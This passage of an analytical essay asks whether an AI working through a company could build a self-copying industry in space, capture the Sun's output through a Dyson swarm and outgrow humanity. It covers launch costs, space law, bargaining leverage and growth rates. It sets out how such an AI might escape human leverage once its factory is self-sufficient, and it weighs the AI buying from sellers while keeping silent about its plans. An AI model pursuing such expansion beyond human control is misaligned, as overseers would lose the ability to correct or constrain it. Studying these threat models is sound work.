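Metzger and colleagues took *p* to be about $10,000, which was typical around 2010, and noted that SpaceX expected to charge $1,500 to $2,400 with a new rocket. For a full commercial launch in late 2026, $3,000 is a reasonable guess, though large customers negotiate prices privately. Google's researchers think the price could fall below $200 by the mid-2030s.

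| Landed on the Moon | Launched to low orbit | Cost at $10,000/kg | Cost at $3,000/kg | Cost at $200/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tonnes | 48 tonnes | $480 million | $144 million | $10 million |
| 41 tonnes | 164 tonnes | $1.6 billion | $492 million | $33 million |
| 83 tonnes | 332 tonnes | $3.3 billion | $1.0 billion | $66 million |
| 100 tonnes | 400 tonnes | $4.0 billion | $1.2 billion | $80 million |

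Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending this year, or roughly $600 million a day, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026). At $3,000 per kilogram, the 41-tonne version would cost less than one day of that spending. The 1980 factory at the old price would cost a week of it.

These figures exclude the lunar landers, the development of the machines and years of operating them, which would probably cost far more than the launches. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), a later paper that builds on the same model, estimates that a crewed lunar outpost would take about 22% of the civil space budgets of the countries behind the International Space Station, and that the outpost and industrial hardware together would take under 30%. An AI could skip the outpost and pay only for the hardware, which is under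 about 8%. If those budgets total roughly $35 billion a year, that is less than $3 billion a year. This estimate might be several times too low, but a large AI company could still afford it, so the main obstacles are engineering and permissions rather than money.

### Computing in orbit

Companies have started to move part of the AI industry into space. In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for clusters of solar-powered satellites that carry its AI chips and exchange data by laser. Google intends to launch two prototypes with the satellite company Planet by early 2027.

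On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates radio, for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbiting data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes SpaceX's description of the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use the full output of its star.

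On November 25, the FCC approved part of SpaceX's application to launch a million orbital data centers, a project now called Starmind, and deferred the rest. The satellites would measure 70 to 75 metres and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX must launch the first satellite by November 2033, half of them by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*). If it only just met the 2038 deadline, it would have to launch about 680 satellites a day for the last two years. Amazon, which is building a rival satellite network, told the FCC that the job would take SpaceX "centuries".

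An AI running on such satellites would no longer need electricity or land on Earth for its computers. Szondy describes this as a way around the physical and regulatory limits on data centres on the ground. But the AI would depend even more on Earth for chips and rockets, because every satellite must be launched from Earth and none can build another. The AI could eventually become more independent with the 12 tonnes of excavators and printers than with a million satellites that only compute.

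Starmind matters to the argument mainly because it gives companies a commercial reason to develop cheap heavy launch, large solar arrays and electronics that survive radiation. An AI could later buy these off the shelf for its own purposes.

### The law an AI's company would have to follow

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which binds more than a hundred countries, including every major space power, is the basis of space law. Under Article I, all states are free to explore and use outer space, but Article II prohibits them from appropriating any part of it, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. A government therefore cannot own an asteroid or give one to the AI's company.

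Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. The state that launches an object, or from whose territory someone launches it, is also liable for the damage the object causes. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, that state must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault, but for damage in space only if it or its people were at fault. Governments therefore have a financial reason to look closely at what they license. The United States also requires launch companies to carry insurance, so insurers have to agree as well.

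National law largely determines what a company may keep. A 2015 US statute entitles American citizens, including companies organised under American law, to own, use and sell resources they extract from asteroids and elsewhere in space, as long as this is consistent with the country's treaty obligations. An AI is not a citizen, but its company could qualify as one under the statute. The statute also disclaims American sovereignty over the places the resources come from. This is similar to fishing on the high seas, where a crew can own its catch even though nobody owns the water.

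Countries that sign the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that the United States and several partners adopted in 2020, agree that extracting space resources is not in itself national appropriation and that they may set up temporary safety zones around their operations. China and Russia have not signed. The 1979 Moon Agreement would have treated the resources of the solar system as the common heritage of mankind and set up an international regime to govern their exploitation, but the leading space powers never ratified it.

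The boundary rule does not require an AI to get a launch licence. Suppose an AI's company launched a rocket from a ship in the open ocean without a licence, harming nobody. The company would break the law of its home country, but it's hard to say whose body, property or territory it would have crossed. Designers who want the AI to ask governments for permission have to require that separately.

In practice the AI would still face legal limits, because the established launch companies don't fly without licences. That protection weakens once a factory in space makes its own machines. The treaties assign responsibility for an object largely according to who launched it, who paid for the launch and where it launched from. If robots made a solar collector out of lunar metal, nobody would have launched it from Earth, and lawyers would have to stretch rules written for rockets to decide which state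 should register it.

### Whether a Dyson swarm is legal

Some people who work on space governance hold that it is already legal to build a Dyson swarm, a large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its output. The claim holds up fairly well when its parts are considered separately. Spacecraft have orbited the Sun on solar power for decades without legal trouble. The Japanese and American space agencies have brought back asteroid samples and treated them as their own. An American company may own what it mines in space, and no treaty limits how many collectors anyone may build.

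The legality of the whole swarm is much more doubtful. Unlike a single solar panel, a swarm that captured nearly all the sunlight would leave other countries with only what its owner let through. A lawyer could reasonably call this appropriation "by means of use", which Article II of the Outer Space Treaty forbids. Article I also gives every other state the freedom to use space, and Article IX requires states to pay due regard to each other's interests and to consult before doing anything likely to interfere harmfully with others. Dismantling an asteroid raises a similar problem, because the distinction between owning the ore and owning the asteroid is hard to apply once a company has removed the whole asteroid.

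Article II of the Outer Space Treaty mentions only *national* appropriation, so one could argue that it doesn't cover private companies. The usual reply is that a state cannot authorise its companies to do what it may not do itself. No international court has ruled on this question or on how much use amounts to appropriation.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries and the Federal Communications Commission licenses radio, but neither license covers operating a mine or factory in space. Officials and companies have argued for years about who should supervise that work.

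It is legal to start building a Dyson swarm today, given the ordinary licences, but it is unclear whether it is legal to finish one. This makes the law hard to rely on, because the first thousand collectors would look like any other solar power project, and a court would have no obvious reason to intervene until the owner was already very powerful.

### What people could demand

People start with a lot of bargaining power. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips, and very few can launch heavy cargo cheaply. Governments can refuse a licence, tax the AI's company or forbid exports. If the suppliers acted together, they could ask for nearly everything the AI expected to gain from getting into space, because it couldn't get there without them.

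Investors and governments could also ask for lasting conditions. Investors might insist on owning the factory and every machine descended from it, so that whatever the machines mined would belong to human shareholders. A government could grant a licence only if a tenth of all future output went to a public trust, or if humans could veto any expansion beyond the Moon.

Once the factory was self-sufficient, nobody on Earth could easily enforce such terms against an ordinary business that changed its mind. An AI that kept the boundary rule might be different. If breaking a promise is a kind of theft, as Lakin holds, the AI would honour the contract even when it no longer needed anything from the other side. People would still lose their leverage when the factory became self-sufficient, but the bargains they had already struck would survive. This is the most hopeful feature of the Earth-bound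 phase, but it depends on someone asking for the right terms before that point.

Suppliers also compete, which makes it hard for them to keep refusing to sell to the AI. Suppose each supplier gains *s* from selling to the AI and loses *h* if the AI gets what it needs from anyone. If a rival is going to sell anyway, selling reduces a supplier's loss from *h* to *h* − *s*, so it sells. If every rival refuses, it still sells whenever *s* is greater than *h*. Refusal can last only if each supplier thinks the harm outweighs the profit and trusts all the others to think so too. If ten suppliers each independently have a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is about 35%.

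Much therefore depends on the number of suppliers, which depends on the chips the machines need. Very few companies can make the chips that run advanced AI, but many can make chips that control a motor. An AI that ran on Earth and sent simple machines into space could choose from many suppliers.

Governments compete too. Metzger and colleagues warn that the first nation to control a self-expanding space industry would keep a permanent industrial lead, and a government that believes this has a strong reason not to refuse permission. The Starmind decision gives some idea of how a regulator behaves under this pressure. Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society petitioned the FCC to refuse the plan (Slashdot, *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites*, 2026), but the FCC approved it in under ten months. Its chairman, Brendan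 Carr, wrote that such constellations would "extend America's lead in Super Intelligence".

In July 2026 the FCC also loosened its satellite rules. According to Breaking Defense (2026), under the reform the agency presumes that an application serves the public interest if it meets certain criteria, and keeps closer review for exceptional cases. But the reform also adds a duty to share data on where satellites are.

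The FCC's 14-page order approving SpaceX's Starmind satellites came with conditions (Boucher, 2026, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*). SpaceX had asked for an exemption from the usual deployment deadlines, but the FCC set deadlines anyway. These set a minimum pace and no maximum, since their purpose is to stop companies from hoarding permissions they don't use. A regulator worried about runaway expansion would want a maximum pace instead.

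Timing may be the biggest weakness in humans' bargaining position. People can demand the most when the AI has nothing in space, but that is also when they have the least reason to worry. Twelve tonnes of equipment on the Moon would look like a research station. By the time it looked like a threat, the AI might be making its own chips there and no longer need Earth to supply them.

### Sellers who don't know what they are selling

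A company that sells the AI a thousand motors agrees to the sale, but it may not know that the motors will help an AI take the asteroid belt. If it knew, it might refuse, so it is unclear whether its consent still counts.

On a literal reading of the boundary rule, the AI violates no boundary if it buys motors from a seller who doesn't know it will use them to take asteroids. The only boundary here is the seller's ownership of the motors, and the AI needs no one's consent to take the asteroids. The seller's ignorance matters only if it makes the sale invalid.

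Lying to a seller would violate the seller's boundary. If the AI's company said the motors were for a hospital, the seller would have agreed to a different sale from the one that took place. Silence is harder to judge. In *Laidlaw v. Organ*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1817, a merchant had bought tobacco in New Orleans after learning, before the news was public, that the war with Britain had ended. The price jumped soon afterward. The Court held that a buyer has no general duty to share what he knows but must not deceive the seller. An AI that bought its motors at the market price and kept quiet about its plans could argue that it had done no more than the merchant did.

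Medicine has a stricter standard. A surgeon has to explain the risks of an operation because the surgeon understands them far better than the patient, who has to live with the result. The AI's position is closer to the surgeon's, because it may know vastly more than the seller about what the sale will lead to, and the seller will have to live with the consequences.

One could add to the rule that a seller's consent doesn't count if the AI withholds a truth that it expects would make the seller refuse. This would improve the rule, but it would forbid much ordinary business, such as buying an undervalued painting at a flea market. The AI would also have to work out what each seller cares about, which the boundary rule was meant to make unnecessary.

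Disclosure might not achieve much. SpaceX told the FCC that it wanted to take the first step towards using the Sun's full power. The FCC approved the application, and Amazon dismissed the plan as a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan". An honest AI could likewise state exactly what it intended to do with the solar system and get its licence because hardly anyone took it seriously.

Even a fully informed seller can consent only for itself, not for the other people who might have wanted the asteroids, including those not yet born. If some of them object later, they can pressure the seller to stop deliveries, but this can work only while the factory needs deliveries. How long that lasts depends on how fast the factory grows after it lands.

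## How a small factory in space could grow to capture the Sun's output

A solar collector on an airless world can power machines that dig up rock, refine it and turn it into more machines and more collectors. The new collectors then power faster digging. If each collector powers the construction of more than one replacement before it wears out, their number grows exponentially until some resource runs out. The final limit is the Sun's output, about 3.8 × 10^26 watts.

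Earth catches almost none of this. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius *R* = 6.37 × 10^6 metres. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance to Earth, *d* = 1.50 × 10^11 metres, it has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth's share is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10,

or one part in 2.2 billion. That comes to about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, roughly ten thousand times as much power as people use. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, by the research group Forethought, estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold on energy captured on Earth, and another billionfold if solar power in space captured everything the Sun emits.

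The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might take a planet apart and surround its star with the material. Dyson soon clarified that a solid shell would be mechanically impossible, so engineers now picture a Dyson swarm of separate collectors. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) points out that a swarm supplies energy while it is still growing, so the early collectors can power the construction of later ones.

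### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how long this would take using material from Mercury. They wanted the swarm to power the launch of probes to other galaxies, but the calculation doesn't depend on the probes. Mercury is close to the Sun, mostly metal, and fairly small. Taking the whole planet apart against its own gravity requires 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun emits in about 80 minutes. Dyson's figure for Jupiter was 800 years of the Sun's total output, according to *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008).

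Armstrong and Sandberg make five assumptions:

- The first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches the machines on Mercury as useful energy.
- A tenth of that energy throws material into space, and the rest goes into refining it or is lost.
- It takes five years to process material into collectors and place them in orbit.
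- Half of the planet's material is usable.

The usable half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere at the planet's distance from the Sun, would come to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. Under these assumptions, the machines would finish dismantling Mercury in 31 years and 85 days, removing most of its mass in the last four years.

This looks too fast. To cover the whole sphere, the collecting area has to grow from 1 km² to 4.2 × 10^16 km², which is about 55 doublings. At five years per doubling, that would take 276 years.

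New collectors start working after a five-year delay, and the swarm much more than doubles in that time. A square kilometre of collectors at Mercury's distance receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight. A third of that, 3 gigawatts, reaches the machines, which use a tenth of it, 300 megawatts, to lift material off Mercury. Lifting a kilogram takes about 9 megajoules, so each square kilometre of collectors can lift 33 kilograms a second. If the machines leave the useless rock behind, that is enough material for about 270 km² of new collectors a year.

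Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, analyses this kind of growth in *The AI industrial explosion part 3*. Suppose each unit of capital makes *a* new units a year, and each new unit takes *L* years to start working. The growth rate λ then settles at the value that satisfies

λ = *a* e^(−λ*L*).

With *a* = 270 and *L* = 5, λ is about 1.1 per year, so the swarm doubles roughly every seven and a half months. Fifty-five doublings take about 35 years, and a slow start adds a year or two. The digging ends five years before the last collectors are in place, and subtracting those five years gives a total close to Armstrong and Sandberg's 31 years.

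By the same formula, the digging would take about 50 years if each collector produced only a tenth as much, and about nine years if the delay fell from five years to one. An AI that wanted to finish quickly would therefore gain far more by speeding up its factories than by making its collectors more efficient.

The energy budget is reasonable too. The plan supplies about 90 megajoules per kilogram lifted, which leaves about 80 for refining and manufacture. Today's industry uses about 76 megajoules to make a kilogram of aluminium and 13 for a kilogram of steel, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 4*.

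The weak point in Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation is the assumption that there are always enough excavators, launchers and factories to use the available energy. The calculation accounts only for energy and a fixed delay. At a growth rate of 1.1 per year, enough machines would have to be built to remove about two-thirds of Mercury in the final year, which is roughly two billion times the mass people now extract from the Earth in a year.

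### Forty-six doublings

A cruder estimate ignores energy and treats the whole industry as one mass that doubles at a steady rate. To grow from 10^9 kilograms to 10^23, about a third of the mass of Mercury, it has to multiply by 10^14, which takes about 46.5 doublings (log₂(10^14)). Starting from a 100-tonne seed factory instead would add only about 13 more. The doubling time therefore matters much more than the starting size, and the best evidence about the doubling time comes from studies of automated industry on Earth.

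*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) starts from US government tables for 2017 showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder replaces every worker with robots and computers, then calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories would have no workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce instead of reinvesting it. In Binder's model, the factories also make the robots that work in them.

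Binder estimates that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double at today's costs. This is the better comparison for space, which has no coal or oil to burn. Redesigning production methods for robots would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Such an economy would need no offices, for example, and could build cheap machines that wear out quickly, because a machine designed to last 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year.

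The shortest estimated doubling time is for solar power alone. Binder designs a panel that is little more than plastic film and lasts one year. The whole system, including storage, long transmission lines and the factories that make all the parts, could double in about two weeks. Robots and chips have longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they might well limit growth more than energy does.

Real robot production grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output doubles about every three years, averaged across types of robot. Output of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months, but from a base of only about 16,000 in 2025. The current supply of precision gear units would cap it at about 500,000 a year, though Epoch AI expects suppliers to expand.

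| Doubling time | Time for 46.5 doublings | What might double at about this rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.8 years | Solar power designed for fast copying |
| One month | 3.9 years | No estimate above gives this figure |
| Six months | 23 years | Automated industry with methods redesigned for robots |
| One year | 46.5 years | Automated industry with 2017 methods |
| Two years | 93 years | The same industry without fossil fuels |
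| Three years | 140 years | Robot production today |

These rates may not carry over to space. A factory on Mercury would have no air or water, no existing suppliers and few of the rich ores that water helped to concentrate on Earth. But it would get far more sunlight. A collector in orbit near Mercury receives about 9,000 watts per square metre all the time, compared with an average of about 200 at a sunny site on Earth.

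Binder also calculates a maximum, and real growth could fall well short of it. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair for human economies, where voters, owners and regulators may want things other than growth. The criticism is weaker for an AI that wants more resources and runs an industry with no customers.

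### Waste heat

Late in the Mercury plan, the collectors would beam much of the Sun's output at Mercury. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post, calculates that if all that power turned into heat, the planet's surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The rock and the launchers would boil at far lower temperatures.

The builders would therefore have to limit the power they sent. A surface of area *A* at temperature *T* radiates σ*AT*⁴ watts, where σ is a physical constant. If half of the delivered energy lifts material and half becomes heat, as the blog post assumes, then dismantling Mercury takes at least

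*t* = (1.8 × 10^30 joules) / σ*AT*⁴.

*t* is about 53 years at 4,000 kelvin, which is around the melting point of the most heat-resistant material known. It is about 850 years at 2,000 kelvin, where Mercury's rock and iron start to melt, and more than 13,000 years at 1,000 kelvin.

This refutes the 31-year figure for the plan as Armstrong and Sandberg describe it, but it weakens the argument about AI less. At the 2,000-kelvin limit, the swarm would already be catching about a millionth of the Sun's output, more than 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI with that much power could move its mining somewhere cooler.

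It could also make thinner collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that a working collector would be mostly film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. The film alone would be about 500 times lighter than their average of 3.92 kilograms per square metre. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) similarly says that Dyson spheres need enormous amounts of material if people live in them, but far less if they only collect energy. A swarm made of the thin film would use about 0.2% of Mercury, allowing for the half of the planet that is unusable. Lifting that much would take about three years at 2,000 kelvin, or 45 years at 1,000.

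An AI that respected human boundaries would have to leave a gap in its swarm for Earth's sunlight. It would lose little energy by doing so, since at Mercury's distance the gap covers only about one part in 70,000 of the sphere at any moment. The swarm's heat would also be a problem for Earth, because nearly all the energy that a swarm uses ends up as heat, which it radiates as infrared. If a complete swarm radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive as much energy again in infrared as it now gets from the Sun. Even a swarm that caught 1% of the Sun's output would add about 3.4 watts per square metre, averaged over Earth's surface, which is close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

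Overheating everyone's land and homes would surely cross a boundary, so the AI would have to point its radiators away from Earth or stop at a smaller swarm. A swarm that captured well under 1% of the Sun's output would still collect millions of times as much sunlight as Earth does.

### Mercury or the asteroids

The main asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, less than 1% of Mercury's. At Armstrong and Sandberg's 3.92 kilograms per square metre, a full swarm would need about 70 times that mass. With the thin film, the belt would provide more than enough material.

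Asteroids are also much easier to take apart. Lifting a kilogram off Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt, takes about a seventieth of the energy it takes on Mercury, and small asteroids have almost no gravity to overcome. Waste heat is less of a problem because the work is spread over many cold bodies, each with its own surface to radiate from. The blog post on Mercury's heat suggests that the builders could start with the asteroids or move on to them once Mercury was too hot.

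The belt's disadvantage is its distance from the Sun. Sunlight there is about 50 times weaker than at Mercury, so the early stages would need far more collectors for the same power. Sending finished collectors closer to the Sun by the usual rocket route would require changing their speed by more than 20 kilometres per second, about five times Mercury's escape velocity. Thin collectors could make the trip without fuel, since a large, light sheet works as a solar sail, but the trip would lengthen the delay *L*, the factor that slows growth most.

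The best plan may well draw raw materials from more than one source, because each lacks something the factory needs. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a self-copying factory on the Moon that uses common lunar minerals but needs some asteroid material to make all of its own parts.

### Parts the factory cannot make

Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of its own parts that a factory can make. A small shortfall in closure hardly matters at first but eventually stops growth, because if a fraction *f* of the industry's mass has to come from Earth, a stockpile of *S* kilograms from Earth can support at most *S*/*f* kilograms of industry.

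If 5% of the factory has to be imported, as in the lunar plan, a stockpile of 100 tonnes of electronics would last a 100-tonne factory for only about four doublings. If the imported share fell to one part in a million, the same stockpile would support 10^11 kilograms, which is a trillionth of the 10^23 kilograms in the doubling calculation. Metzger and colleagues expect chips to become too expensive to launch within a few decades.

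*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes probes that make most of their own parts but carry computers, sensors and radios from Earth. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes replacing most of the electronics with mechanical controls that machines could build from asteroid rock using 18th- and 19th-century methods. One spacecraft would bring enough of the remaining parts, which the paper calls "vitamins", for 3,000 robots. Starting from a single robot, the supply would run out after between 11 and 12 doublings, and copying would stop.

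Readers of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* argued about whether chips would also hold back growth on Earth. One thought that chip production would be very hard to double every year because it is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chip production makes up a small share of the capital such an economy needs, so the economy could build more of it. Another reader suggested that only the most advanced chips would be hard to scale. That would help a factory in space, because its excavators and mirrors could probably use crude chips, but the factory would still have to make those chips from rock.

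Scarce elements are less of a threat. Binder's plastic solar panels would use up Earth's known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, roughly five times the power people use now, and tin would run short at about 1,000 terawatts. But Binder expects that designs without caesium are possible, and Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm is mostly plain mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines. This design needs a lot of iron, which Mercury has.

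### Breakdowns and collisions

Electronics in space need shielding or error-correcting software to cope with radiation, and large radiators to get rid of heat, according to a Scientific American article on orbital data centres. The shielding and radiators add mass. Collectors would still fail, but in the Mercury plan each one supplies the energy to build so many others that ordinary breakdowns hardly matter. If collectors lasted only a year on average, the doubling time would rise from about seven and a half months to eight and a half.

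Collisions are more dangerous because one failure can cause others. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, studies what happens to a swarm after its guidance fails. If the orbits are random, the average time before another object hits a given collector is roughly

*t* ≈ (orbital period) / 2π*F*,

where *F* is the fraction of the sky around the star that the swarm covers. For a complete swarm at Mercury's distance this is about two weeks. Each crash also throws out fragments fast enough to wreck other collectors, so the swarm could grind itself to dust sooner than that.

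The time between collisions, *t*, gets longer as the fraction of the sky covered, *F*, gets smaller. A swarm covering a millionth of the sky would go tens of thousands of years between collisions, so they are no obstacle to starting one. A nearly complete swarm would need constant steering, which Armstrong and Sandberg consider a manageable coordination problem.

### What nobody has built

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, in which they work out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly achieve. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that any task that can be done can be automated. Plants already build copies of themselves from sunlight, air and soil, so self-copying is possible. But no one has yet built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself from rock and sunlight.

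Thornburg, a space engineer interviewed by Fortune (2026) about data centres in orbit, warned that sound physics does not mean anyone can build quickly or at scale. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, complain that people have thought hard about how capable AI will become but have rarely worked out how difficult it would be to build a Dyson sphere. They know of only one public study that combines exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI labour, Binder's work on solar power. That study is set on Earth and leaves out the chips and robots.

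The evidence is therefore strong that there is enough energy and material, but weak on how fast an industry in space could grow. For an AI with no deadline, speed matters less than whether the factory can make all its own parts (closure). A factory that could, and that doubled its mass every ten years, would still reach 10^23 kilograms in 465 years, whereas one that always needed chips from Earth could grow only as fast as people chose to supply them.

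## Whether the first to expand outgrows everyone else

If ten companies each had a self-copying factory of about the same size in space, none of them would dominate the others. An AI gains a lasting lead only if nobody else builds up comparable resources, which depends on how soon its rivals start and how fast they grow.

Most of the work on this question concerns countries. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce almost all of the world's output. Such a country would have a decisive strategic advantage without having attacked anyone, so its position would be much like that of an AI that respects human boundaries. Davidson calls the analysis speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this.

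### Growth that speeds up

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. Davidson's argument is about accelerating growth, which he expects once an economy can spend its output on building more workers.

In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If that rate is *kY* when output is *Y*, then

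*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start. Take two actors, A and B, that start with outputs of 60 and 40, and let *k* be 0.001. A begins by growing at 6% a year and B at 4%.

| Year | A's output | B's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.6 | 15,000 | 119 | 99% |

B's output triples over this period, and B still ends up with less than 1% of the total.

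The formula gives A infinite output a few weeks after the last row, which is impossible. Suppose instead that physical limits cap growth at some top speed. With these numbers, B reaches any given size on the accelerating path eight years and four months after A, so A spends that much longer at top speed. If the top speed is one doubling every seven years, A has about 70% of the total by the time B reaches that speed. At one doubling every two years A has 95%, and at one doubling a year 99.7%. Davidson similarly thinks that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of it. Binder estimates that automated industry would double about that fast or faster.

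### Trade and copying

Trade between countries also changes who counts as A. If the countries outside the United States trade freely with each other, they grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so on its own it would be B, and the bloc producing the other three-quarters would be A.

A country therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Davidson also thinks the United States could exceed half alone. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%.

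But no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about printing chips. Davidson replies that the other countries would suffer too. If output fell to a third of its former level everywhere, each country's share of world output would stay the same and the leader would still outgrow the others. An economy that doubles every year would also recover the lost output quickly. A leader could avoid most of the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually.

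Davidson worries much more about copying. Imitating a technology is easier than inventing it, which is how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for decades. A leader that sells robots abroad can hardly stop buyers from taking one apart, and it would want to sell because most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries. AI companies competing for customers would teach factories in Germany, for example, to build the new machines, and those machines would build the next generation there. To prevent this, a government would have to forbid many of its companies' most profitable sales. Davidson thinks the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

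One critic replied that people copy at human speed. Suppose AI in the leading country develops technology 100 times faster than normal, while engineers elsewhere still need a year to work out how a new robot was made. By the time they finish, the robot is effectively a century out of date. Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying about as much as inventing. The critic accepted this for countries with equally good AI, but expected other countries to be months behind, and six months at 100 times the normal pace equals 50 years of progress. So a lot depends on how much worse the copiers' AI is. In March 2026, the economist Phil Trammell also discussed why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones after full automation, on Forethought's podcast *ForeCast*.

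### Making a lead permanent

Davidson's Grabbing New Resources Argument is a separate argument about space. Almost all the Sun's energy misses Earth, so a country that took control of the solar system's resources would have far more than everyone else combined, regardless of growth on Earth.

A country with 60% of world output might manage to take only 60% of the resources in space, because other countries would be taking the rest. They would have a strong reason to, since a rival that took everything could dominate them. In that case, expansion into space would leave each country's share of total output unchanged.

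Davidson concludes that taking resources in space can make an existing lead permanent, but cannot create one unless the race is winner-takes-all. Suppose the leading country has reached 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. If everyone stays on Earth, the leader eventually runs out of things to invent, the others copy what it has, and its lead shrinks. If it takes 90% of the solar system's energy and material while it is still ahead, the others will have only a tenth even after they copy all its technology. Davidson leaves open whether the race for space is winner-takes-all.

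If everyone takes resources in proportion to what they already have, an AI that is far ahead when expansion begins can keep its lead, but one that starts out small needs some further advantage to get ahead.

### One company against everyone

An AI that works through a human-owned company is closer to another case that Davidson considers, in which a single company outgrows the rest of the world. The company first gets a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else does. Then, before a competitor catches up in AI, it has to build up more physical capital (factories, machines, robots) than everyone else has.

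Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of capital that can copy itself, and has nine months left. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion,

compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world.

Davidson would bet against this. He expects physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI can do all human work. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. Reaching $400 trillion would take more than eight and a half years, even if nobody else built anything. Governments would also have strong reasons to intervene, because industry on that scale can make weapons. Davidson later found the scenario more plausible, because the company's AI might improve a great deal before its monopoly ended, but he still bet against it. He then thought the most likely starting point was a six-month lead and $250 billion of capital.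 Doubling every month for six months would turn that into $16 trillion, so the doublings would have to get much faster for the company to outgrow everyone else.

Most of that $400 trillion is things like roads, buildings and power stations on Earth, which don't stop anyone from mining an asteroid. A company that wanted the solar system's resources would only have to outgrow what its rivals had put into space, which is very little so far.

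### A four-year head start

In November 2025, JordanStone, an astrobiologist at Imperial College London who writes about space governance, described such a race as having three stages at which a single actor could take control of humanity's long-term future. An actor could dominate Earth through AI or self-copying machines, the solar system through a Dyson swarm, or the galaxy by reaching most other stars first. JordanStone guesses that events on Earth will determine about 70% of the outcome, competition over the Sun about 30%, and the race to other stars almost none.

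Competition for the Sun's energy rewards an early start because collectors power the construction of more collectors. To catch up, a rival needs about 80 times the first actor's initial investment if it starts four years later, or about 150 times if it starts five years later. If the first actor spent $500 million, the rival would have to spend $40 billion after four years or $75 billion after five, assuming that anyone could build and launch so much equipment.

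These multipliers roughly match the Mercury plan. The plan's calculated growth rate of 1.1 per year gives a factor of 81 after four years and 245 after five, so JordanStone's second figure is somewhat cautious. Some of the energy figures in the same model are wrong. In it, a swarm that is 0.1% complete has 700 million times as much energy as Earth. The correct figure is about 2 million times the sunlight that reaches Earth, or about 20 billion times the power that people use, and either is large enough to support the argument.

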